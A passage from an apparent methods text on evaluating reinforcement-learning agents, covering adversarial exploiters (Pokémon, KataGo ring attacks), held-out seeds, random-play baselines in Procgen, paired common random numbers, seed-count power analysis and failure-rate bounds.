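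A fixed training opponent did much less harm in *Loyal Agents*. Huang and colleagues trained language-model agents to act for a client in negotiations, complaints and applications without revealing private information, such as the client's maximum budget. The opponent was a second language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which did not learn during training. It read each reply and tried to infer the client's secrets. The agent was rewarded for progress on the task and penalised for every secret the opponent could recover.

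The main measure is leakage, the share of private information that the opponent can recover, weighted by how damaging that information is. Training reduced leakage for an agent based on Qwen3-4B from 57.7% to 14.3% against the training opponent. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, which this agent had never faced, leakage fell from 54.1% to 16.6%. The agent kept 86.5% of the reduction against the new opponent, and a second agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept 82.5%.

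The task probably explains why so much carried over in *Loyal Agents* and so little did for ShinkaEvolve. An agent that leaves a client's budget out of its reply hides it from every reader, whereas a good route in capture the flag depends on where the defenders go. The new reader in *Loyal Agents* also had the same instructions as the old one, and nobody had trained it to extract secrets from these particular agents.

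The choice of training opponent still mattered. An agent trained with Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked 37.3% against the Qwen opponent, while agents trained with the Qwen opponent leaked 19.0% on average. Huang and colleagues think agents learned more from the Qwen opponent. But the agent trained with Claude Haiku 4.5 was facing a new opponent, unlike the others, so the comparison cannot show whether it had learned less or whether what it learned transferred poorly. Another agent, trained without an opponent by checking its replies against a fixed list of secrets, leaked 41.6%. It may have learned to avoid stating secrets outright while still giving clues that let a reader work them out.

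### Opponents that search for weaknesses

Angliss and colleagues trained opponents to find weaknesses in their Pokémon agents. They froze the best agent for each number of training teams and trained an exploiter against it. Each exploiter started from the network that imitated humans. After three million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of games against all four agents. An exploiter could win no more than half its games on average against an agent that played an equilibrium strategy. Training on 30 teams made an agent better with new teams but gave it no measurable protection against exploiters.

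Fictitious play did not protect against this either. In theory its pool approaches an equilibrium, but the researchers tested the final member of the pool, which that guarantee does not cover. Their networks are also only approximate best replies.

People can also search for an agent's weaknesses. The best single-team agent won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But strong players adapted and beat it after enough games in a row.

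The best-known case comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by luring the program into serious blunders. Its most reliable method was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones, then capture the whole ring. Human experts learned this method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

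KataGo learned by self-play on a far larger scale than any experiment described above. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beat KataGo, and KataGo beats every amateur who does not know the trick, which is the same kind of circle as in the Pokémon results. Self-play gave KataGo very little practice against opponents that tried to build such rings of stones, because no version of KataGo played that way.

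Later attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: adding handmade examples of the dangerous positions to training, alternating between training new adversaries and training the program to beat them, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring, so the programs had learned to counter particular versions of the attack but not the attack in general.

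An average score against random opponents cannot reveal such a weakness, because random play hardly ever reaches it. Suppose an agent collapses after a particular sequence of ten enemy moves. A random player choosing among five moves each time would produce that sequence about once in 10 million (5^10) attempts. The sequence would almost certainly not appear in a thousand test games, but an opponent that knows it can play it every time. The best single-team Pokémon agent won 99 of 100 games against random play, but its exploiter beat it in nearly every game.

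A poor score against random play is much more informative than a good one. In Territory Paint Wars, a win rate of 21.6% revealed a failure that was not visible in self-play scores. A win rate of 99% rules out that kind of collapse but is almost no evidence of how the agent would do against an opponent that studies it.

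## How generalisation to unseen randomness is measured

Every test of generalisation, including matches against a random player, varies part of the randomness and keeps the rest fixed, so it can show only whether the agent depends on the part that varies. The test that takes the least effort repeats the same actions and deliberately varies nothing.

### Replaying a fixed list of actions

A tester records the actions from one episode, restarts the environment and replays them several times, regardless of what happens. If every replay gives the same result, the environment is probably deterministic, and a program like the Brute could do well in it. If the results differ, something random affected them.

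*DSLE* (Gezgin, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on the video game Dark Souls: Remastered. Its software runs the unmodified commercial game and starts each fight from the same saved position. The agent picks one of 14 actions about four times a second. Ten runs against the game's first boss each repeated the same cycle of attack, move forward, attack and roll forward for up to 200 steps. The runs diverged at step 12, about three seconds into the fight, and lasted between 134 and 200 steps.

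The fight can therefore unfold differently from the same saved position, even with the same seed. The seeds in the researchers' scripts control only the agent's side, such as its starting weights, not the game's own randomness. An agent could still memorise the opening seconds, which hardly vary, but no fixed list of actions will reliably work for the whole fight. The test does not show where the randomness comes from. It could be the boss's choice of attacks or, because the game runs in real time, small differences in timing.

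The same method can test a trained agent. The tester lets the agent play on new traces, then plays its recorded action lists on other new traces and compares the average scores. An agent that always plays paper against the original rock-paper-scissors opponent scores +0.25 either way, so its observations add nothing. Against SWITCHBOT, which never repeats its own last move, a good agent averages about +0.5 and its recorded lists average 0, so its whole score comes from reacting to what it observes.

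A large difference shows that an agent reacts to what it sees, but not that it has learned a general rule. The maze agents that had memorised their levels also reacted at every step, so sticky actions failed to expose them. The agent that always plays paper shows that a small difference doesn't prove memorisation.

### Held-out traces and three sets of seeds

To find out whether an agent has memorised its training traces, testers have to run it on traces it was not trained on. In a simulator, they usually do this by keeping some environment seeds out of training. One set of seeds for training and another for testing are enough only if nobody uses the test results to make choices about the agent.

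Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an agent, each with a true win rate of 50%. Each version plays 100 games of its own, so its measured win rate has a standard error of five percentage points. The best of the 20 measured rates will be about 59% on average. If the developer picks that version and reports its 59%, the extra nine points are luck and will disappear on new games. To avoid this, the developer can test the chosen version on a third set of seeds, kept unused until all choices have been made.

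*TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) uses three such sets to compare training methods for teams of agents that search for targets, take measurements or fight wildfires. Environment seeds from 301 upwards generate about 12,000 training worlds. A validation set starting at seed 100 is used to tune each method's settings and track progress. Seeds 201 to 300 generate the 100 worlds of the final test, which were not used for tuning. The paper also tests the last policy from each training run instead of the one that performed best during training, which removes another chance to select a policy that was only lucky.

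Two different seeds can generate the same layout in a small world. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), an audit of agents in small grid worlds, therefore compares the maps themselves and removes any that occur twice, whether within one set or across two. With recorded data, such as a log of demand, holding out single hours puts each test hour between two training hours that closely resemble it. Holding out whole weeks gives a fairer test, provided the agent's actions would not have changed the recorded events.

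Held-out traces still follow the original probabilities, so a test on them cannot show what happens when those change.

### Changing the probabilities in steps

Testing an agent once under changed probabilities gives a single score, which depends heavily on how large a change the tester chose. In a graded test, the tester changes the probabilities in steps, uses new random draws at each step, and plots the score against the size of the change.

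In the earlier haulage example, the firm's agent trained at a storm rate of 10% and always takes the mountain pass, which earns an average of 1 − 6p per day, where p is the chance of a storm. The valley road always earns 0.3.

| Chance of a storm | Agent's score | Best possible score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 10% (as in training) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
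| 20% | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 30% | −0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The series should include new draws at the original storm rate, to separate memorisation from the effect of changing the rate. This agent does as well on those draws as it did in training, and its losses start only when storms become more frequent.

More storms lower the best possible score, so an agent's score can fall even if it chooses the best road. When the storm rate rises from 10% to 15%, the agent's score falls by 0.3 and the best possible score falls by 0.1, so only 0.2 of the loss is due to the agent's choice of road. In most tasks nobody knows the best possible score. Testers can train a new agent at each storm rate and use its score instead, but if that agent falls short of the best possible score, they will underestimate the original agent's shortfall.

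The shape of the curve also helps to show how an agent works. In this example, a fixed policy gives a straight line. An agent that counts storms would probably do worst, relative to the best possible score, at moderate increases, because a rise from 10% to 15% takes a long time to detect, while a rise to 50% is obvious within a couple of weeks. Since detection takes time, such an agent may look no better than a fixed policy over 30 days but far better over a year, so it is also useful to plot the score against the time since the change.

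Testers can grade opponents in a similar way, for instance by how exploitable they are. StratFormer, the poker agent that tries to work out how its opponent plays, lost clearly to a player who called slightly too often but roughly broke even against one who called far too often. Testers who used only the more extreme player would have missed the problem.

A graded test covers only the kind of change the tester thought of. Raising the storm rate, for example, does not show how the agent would perform if storms came in clusters or the valley road flooded.

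### What random play would have scored

Even on the right traces, a score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) uses the score of a player that picks every action uniformly at random. The study covers eight of the 16 games in Procgen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels. In each game, Keshari trained six agents with PPO on 200 levels for eight million steps, three with one kind of network and three with another. Each agent then played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on a set of 100 new levels. The random player played on the same selections of levels.

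The study also compares two ways of using the same trained agent. A policy network gives each of Procgen's 15 actions a probability. The tester can draw an action at random according to those probabilities, as happens during training, or always take the most probable one. These are the average scores on new levels:

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Most probable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
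| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the agents scored five times as much as random play when they sampled their actions, and about half as much as random play when they always took the most probable one. This happened in all six runs. In Fruitbot, the agents scored higher when they always took the most probable action, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other.

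An agent that always takes its most probable action can get stuck. In Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game, such an agent kept repeating its first wrong answer. An agent that samples its actions will eventually try something else.

Keshari also tested another explanation. Several of the 15 actions have the same effect, and in Miner three of them move the agent left. A policy could give each of those three a probability of 15%, for a total of 45%, and still choose "up" at 20%. Keshari so added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the largest. No game's score improved significantly, and Miner's fell slightly further, from 0.60 to 0.47. This makes getting stuck the more likely explanation, although the grouping of actions was only approximate and no experiment tested that explanation directly.

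With sampled actions, the agents scored clearly above random play in five of the eight games. In Bigfish and Bossfight, all six runs beat random play, but their scores varied too much for a firm conclusion after Keshari corrected for testing eight games. In Heist, the agents did no better than random play.

### Why the gap in Heist says so little

A level of Heist pays 10 if the agent completes it and 0 otherwise, so an average score of 3 means the agent completes 30% of levels. Keshari also trained agents on this game for 25 million steps. The table gives the scores with sampled actions.

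| Player | Training levels | New levels | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| Trained for 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

The agents with more training completed 69% of their training levels but only 30% of new ones, slightly fewer than random play. Their gap is more than twice as large as that of the agents with less training, yet they were no worse on new levels. They had simply learned more about the 200 levels they trained on. (The longer runs also used 256 copies of the game in parallel instead of 16, so training length was not the only difference.)

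The gap between scores on training levels and new levels is a reasonable measure of how much these agents had memorised but, as Kirk and colleagues warned, it means little without the scores themselves. In Keshari's comparison of the two kinds of network, one had a gap of 4.47 after the longer training and the other 3.41, a statistically significant difference. About a third of that difference arose because the second network scored lower on the training levels, and neither network was distinguishable from random play on new levels. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence of better generalisation.

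When the agents with less training always took their most probable action, they scored 1.16 on training levels and 0.45 on new ones. The gap of 0.71 looks better still, but both scores are lower than that of random play.

Random play also has a gap, 0.39, although it cannot have memorised anything. That gap is within the margin of error here, but one set of levels can be easier than the other, so a small gap may have nothing to do with the agent.

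The choice of levels also affected the conclusions. By default, Procgen draws a different selection of test levels for each evaluation. Keshari compared the two networks' scores on three selections of new Heist levels. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the networks were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so an unseeded draw could have determined whether they reported a significant difference. Keshari recommends fixing the seeds for every draw and choosing the statistical tests before looking at the results.

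Many published evaluations leave such choices to default settings. Keshari examined the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects, eleven of which test on held-out levels. All eleven sample actions from their policy-gradient agents, but nine do not set this explicitly where the evaluation runs. Six report a running average taken during training, which mixes the scores of several successive policies. The audit covers released code, and Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong.

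The agents in this study were weaker than those in most published work, partly because of their short training, so other agents may be less sensitive to how they choose actions. Beating random play is also a low bar. The Procgen paper used a stricter reference, an agent trained without seeing the screen. Such an agent can't react to the level, so its score shows roughly how well an agent can do blind. By that standard, the agents in Dodgeball, CoinRun, Bigfish and Bossfight had learned little or nothing that carried over to new levels.

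### Comparing two agents on identical traces

Luck often affects the difference between two agents' scores more than skill does. Testers can remove much of this effect by running both agents on the same traces and comparing their scores on each one.

Let X and Y be the two agents' scores in an episode, σx and σy their standard deviations, and ρ the correlation between them. The variance of the difference is

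Var(X − Y) = σx² + σy² − 2ρσxσy

If each agent gets its own independent traces, ρ is 0 and the last term disappears. When σx = σy = σ, the variance is 2σ² on separate traces and 2σ²(1 − ρ) on shared ones. The number of episodes needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance, so sharing traces with a correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of episodes to a tenth.

Suppose two ordering rules for a shop differ by 10 in average daily profit, and each rule's profit has a standard deviation of 50 from day to day. If we test the rules on separate days, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 200 days per rule. Testing both rules on the same days reduces this to about 20 days if their profits have a correlation of 0.9.

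*FlowCred* (2026) proves the same formula but uses it to compare candidates when training a text-to-video system. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes that studies of learning agents usually run each method on its own seeds, and that researchers value seeds mainly for reproducibility.

Sharing traces helps only if the two policies' results are positively correlated. They usually are, since a bad week for one ordering rule tends to be bad for the other. The haulage firm's storm contract is an exception, because it pays off on exactly the days when the pass loses money. Their correlation is −1, so comparing them on shared days takes twice as many episodes as comparing them on separate days. A short pilot is enough to estimate the correlation.

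The analysis has to use the pairs too, by subtracting the scores trace by trace and analysing the differences. Saleh Abadi and colleagues do this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in one agent's favour outweigh those in the other's. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021), which compares policies for managing a queue, warns that shared random numbers make the two sets of results correlated, and suggests shuffling each set before comparing them. Shuffling leaves both averages unchanged, so a test that assumes independent samples would still misjudge the uncertainty.

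Shared traces also provide a check on the simulator, because two policies that make the same decisions should get exactly the same score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) compares rules for deciding how many answers a language model should generate to each prompt, using the same random draws, fixed in advance, for every rule. In a setting where a rule that takes delays into account should behave like one that ignores them, their results match exactly.

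### When equal seeds give different events

Two agents given the same environment seed can still face different events. A typical simulator takes its random numbers in order from a single stream, so if one agent's action makes the simulator use an extra number, every later random event uses a different number.

Suppose a shop simulator uses one random number a day for demand, and another for delivery time whenever the agent places an order. On Monday, one agent orders nothing and another places an order.

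| Random number | Use with the first agent | Use with the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Monday's demand | Monday's demand |
| 2nd | Tuesday's demand | Delivery time of Monday's order |
| 3rd | Wednesday's demand | Tuesday's demand |
| 4th | Thursday's demand | Wednesday's demand |

From Tuesday on, the two agents face different demand. The comparison is still right on average, because each agent's demand still follows the correct probabilities. But the correlation between their scores falls towards 0, and so does the saving from shared traces. A tester who relied on the formula and ran only 20 days would need many more.

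*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this problem in simulations that compare health policies. It proposes calculating each random number from the base seed and a label for the event, such as "demand, Tuesday", instead of taking the next number in a stream. Tuesday's demand then stays the same however many other numbers the simulator has used. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) applies a similar method to simulated epidemics, with a separate number for each decision by each person at each time step. For the shop, separate generators for demand and deliveries are enough, as long as the simulator uses exactly one demand number every day.

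Testers can check whether both agents faced the same exogenous events by logging the events and comparing the logs. In Dark Souls, testers cannot give both agents the same sequence of events because the environment does not let them control the game's randomness, so they have to run more fights instead.

### How many training runs and how many maps

Testing one trained agent on thousands of traces measures that agent's performance precisely, but it doesn't show how good the training method is, because training with a different seed might produce a better or worse agent.

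Reveron-Fonseca measured how much each source of chance matters in a simple task. An agent in a seven-by-seven grid sees only the area in front of it and has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. The study compared an LSTM network, which carries a memory from step to step, with an MLP network, which responds only to its current view. Each trained on 64 maps with the same 30 training seeds and was then tested on 64 other maps. The LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of test maps and the MLP on 58.9%.

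After training, every agent played the test maps three more times with new random draws for its own actions. This made it possible to separate four sources of variation. For n_s training seeds, n_m maps and n_r plays of each map, the variance of a method's average score is

σ²(seed)/n_s + σ²(seed × map)/(n_s n_m) + σ²(noise)/(n_s n_m n_r) + σ²(map)/n_m

The first term reflects differences between training runs. The seed × map term arises because some runs do unusually well or badly on particular maps, and the noise term comes from the agent's randomly sampled actions. The last term arises because some maps are harder for every agent.

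Only more training runs can reduce the first term. Among the 30 LSTM runs, success rates had a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so two runs that differ only in their training seed would typically be about 10 points apart. The main weakness in the comparison by Saleh Abadi and colleagues is that they trained each method with a single seed, although they tested it on 100 unseen worlds. They describe their results as conditional on that seed.

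Reveron-Fonseca used these variances to calculate how many training seeds a comparison would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between the two networks. Both networks use the same seeds, and each agent plays every map once.

| Measure | Difference of 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after training | 43 | 11 | 3 |
| Average success during training | 9 | 3 | 2 |
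| Whether the agent "acquired" the task | 369 | 93 | 24 |

The last measure is whether an agent reaches a success rate of at least 75% in two checks in a row. An agent near that threshold can pass or fail by luck. When the checks were repeated on the saved LSTM agents with new random draws for their actions, the result changed for 8 of the 30 runs. To detect a 10-point difference, this measure needs 93 seeds if the checks are played once and 46 if they are played three times. For success after training, playing three times reduces the number of seeds only from 11 to 9, because most of the variation in that measure comes from real differences between runs.

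These numbers apply to the 64 maps on which both networks were tested. A claim about maps in general has to allow for the chance that those 64 were unusually easy or hard, or happened to suit one network. Reveron-Fonseca would need 21 seeds to measure the difference between the networks to within 5 points on the fixed maps, but 178 to do so for maps in general.

For the MLP's own success rate, no number of seeds would be enough. Its map variance is 0.0911, so with 64 maps the last term alone gives a margin of

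1.96 × √(0.0911/64) ≈ 0.074

or 7.4 points either way. Getting that margin down to 5 points takes about 140 maps, even with unlimited training runs. The figures come from one small task and one training method, so they are not a rule for other work. A pilot of the same kind can supply the variances for another task.

### Memory or a clock

Even a large, repeatable difference can be explained wrongly. The LSTM's 25-point lead could be due to its memory of parts of the map it can no longer see, which is the natural explanation, or to its ability to count steps, which the MLP lacks. Time matters in this task because the reward for picking up the ball falls with each step and the episode ends after 32 steps.

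Reveron-Fonseca tested this explanation by giving the MLP a clock, an extra input giving the current step number. Other versions changed the size of the MLP or erased the LSTM's memory before every step. Training lasted 300,000 steps instead of 200,000, and the final test used 64 further maps. Reveron-Fonseca decided on the main analysis before running any agent on those maps.

| Agent | Success without a clock | Success with a clock |
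|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0% | not tested |
| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| MLP about as large as the LSTM | 65.1% | 91.7% |
| Small MLP | 61.9% | 90.7% |

With the clock, every memoryless network scored within about 5 points of the LSTM, while making the MLP four times larger added only about 3 points. Most of the LSTM's advantage therefore came from tracking time. Reveron-Fonseca also found that a simple formula could recover the step number fairly accurately from the LSTM's internal state.

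Memorisation cannot explain these results, even though a step counter is all an agent needs to memorise a fixed sequence, because the agents had never seen the test maps. The clock probably helps because the same view is worth more early in an episode than late, and a network that can't tell early from late learns from estimates that mix the two. The study did not test this with a reward that ignores time. Reveron-Fonseca also added several of the clock comparisons after seeing earlier results, and those used only ten training seeds each, although the clock helped on every one of them.

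### When no failures occur

Average scores are a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. An agent that runs a reservoir well for 999 days and floods a town on the next may still have an excellent average. When testers have seen no failures, they want to know how likely one could still be.

Let p be the probability that the agent fails in one episode. If the episodes are independent, the probability of no failures in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

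(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 100 episodes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. If one failure occurs in n episodes, the upper limit on the rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

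The same calculation gives an upper limit on the success rate of an agent that never succeeds. In Dark Souls, Gezgin and colleagues ran a simple scripted player for 100 fights against each of four harder bosses, and it lost every fight. Its true chance of beating each boss could still be as high as 3%. A DQN agent lost all 12,549 of its fights against one of these bosses. The limit would be 0.024%, but it does not apply to any single policy, because the fights took place during five training runs in which the policy kept changing.

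The episodes must also be independent. If a deterministic agent plays 1,000 episodes on only ten different traces, it repeats the same ten results, so n is 10. If developers repair the agent after a failure, they need to test it on new traces. Passing the original traces is no longer evidence that the agent generalises, because they changed it to pass them.

Testers can simulate fewer days when they know where failures are likely. Suppose the haulage agent could have an accident only on stormy days, which make up 10% of the total. If it completes 300 simulated stormy days without an accident, its accident rate is at most about 1% per stormy day, or 0.1% per day overall. Establishing the same limit with days sampled at random would take about 3,000 days. This saving depends on the assumption that calm days are safe, which needs separate evidence.

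The limit holds only for the distribution that produced the test episodes. If the storm rate doubles, the haulage agent's limit doubles to 0.2% per day. If the valley road floods and no test included a flood, the limit does not apply, since an agent that fails in every flood would also have passed every test. The limit also does not apply to an opponent that looks for weaknesses.
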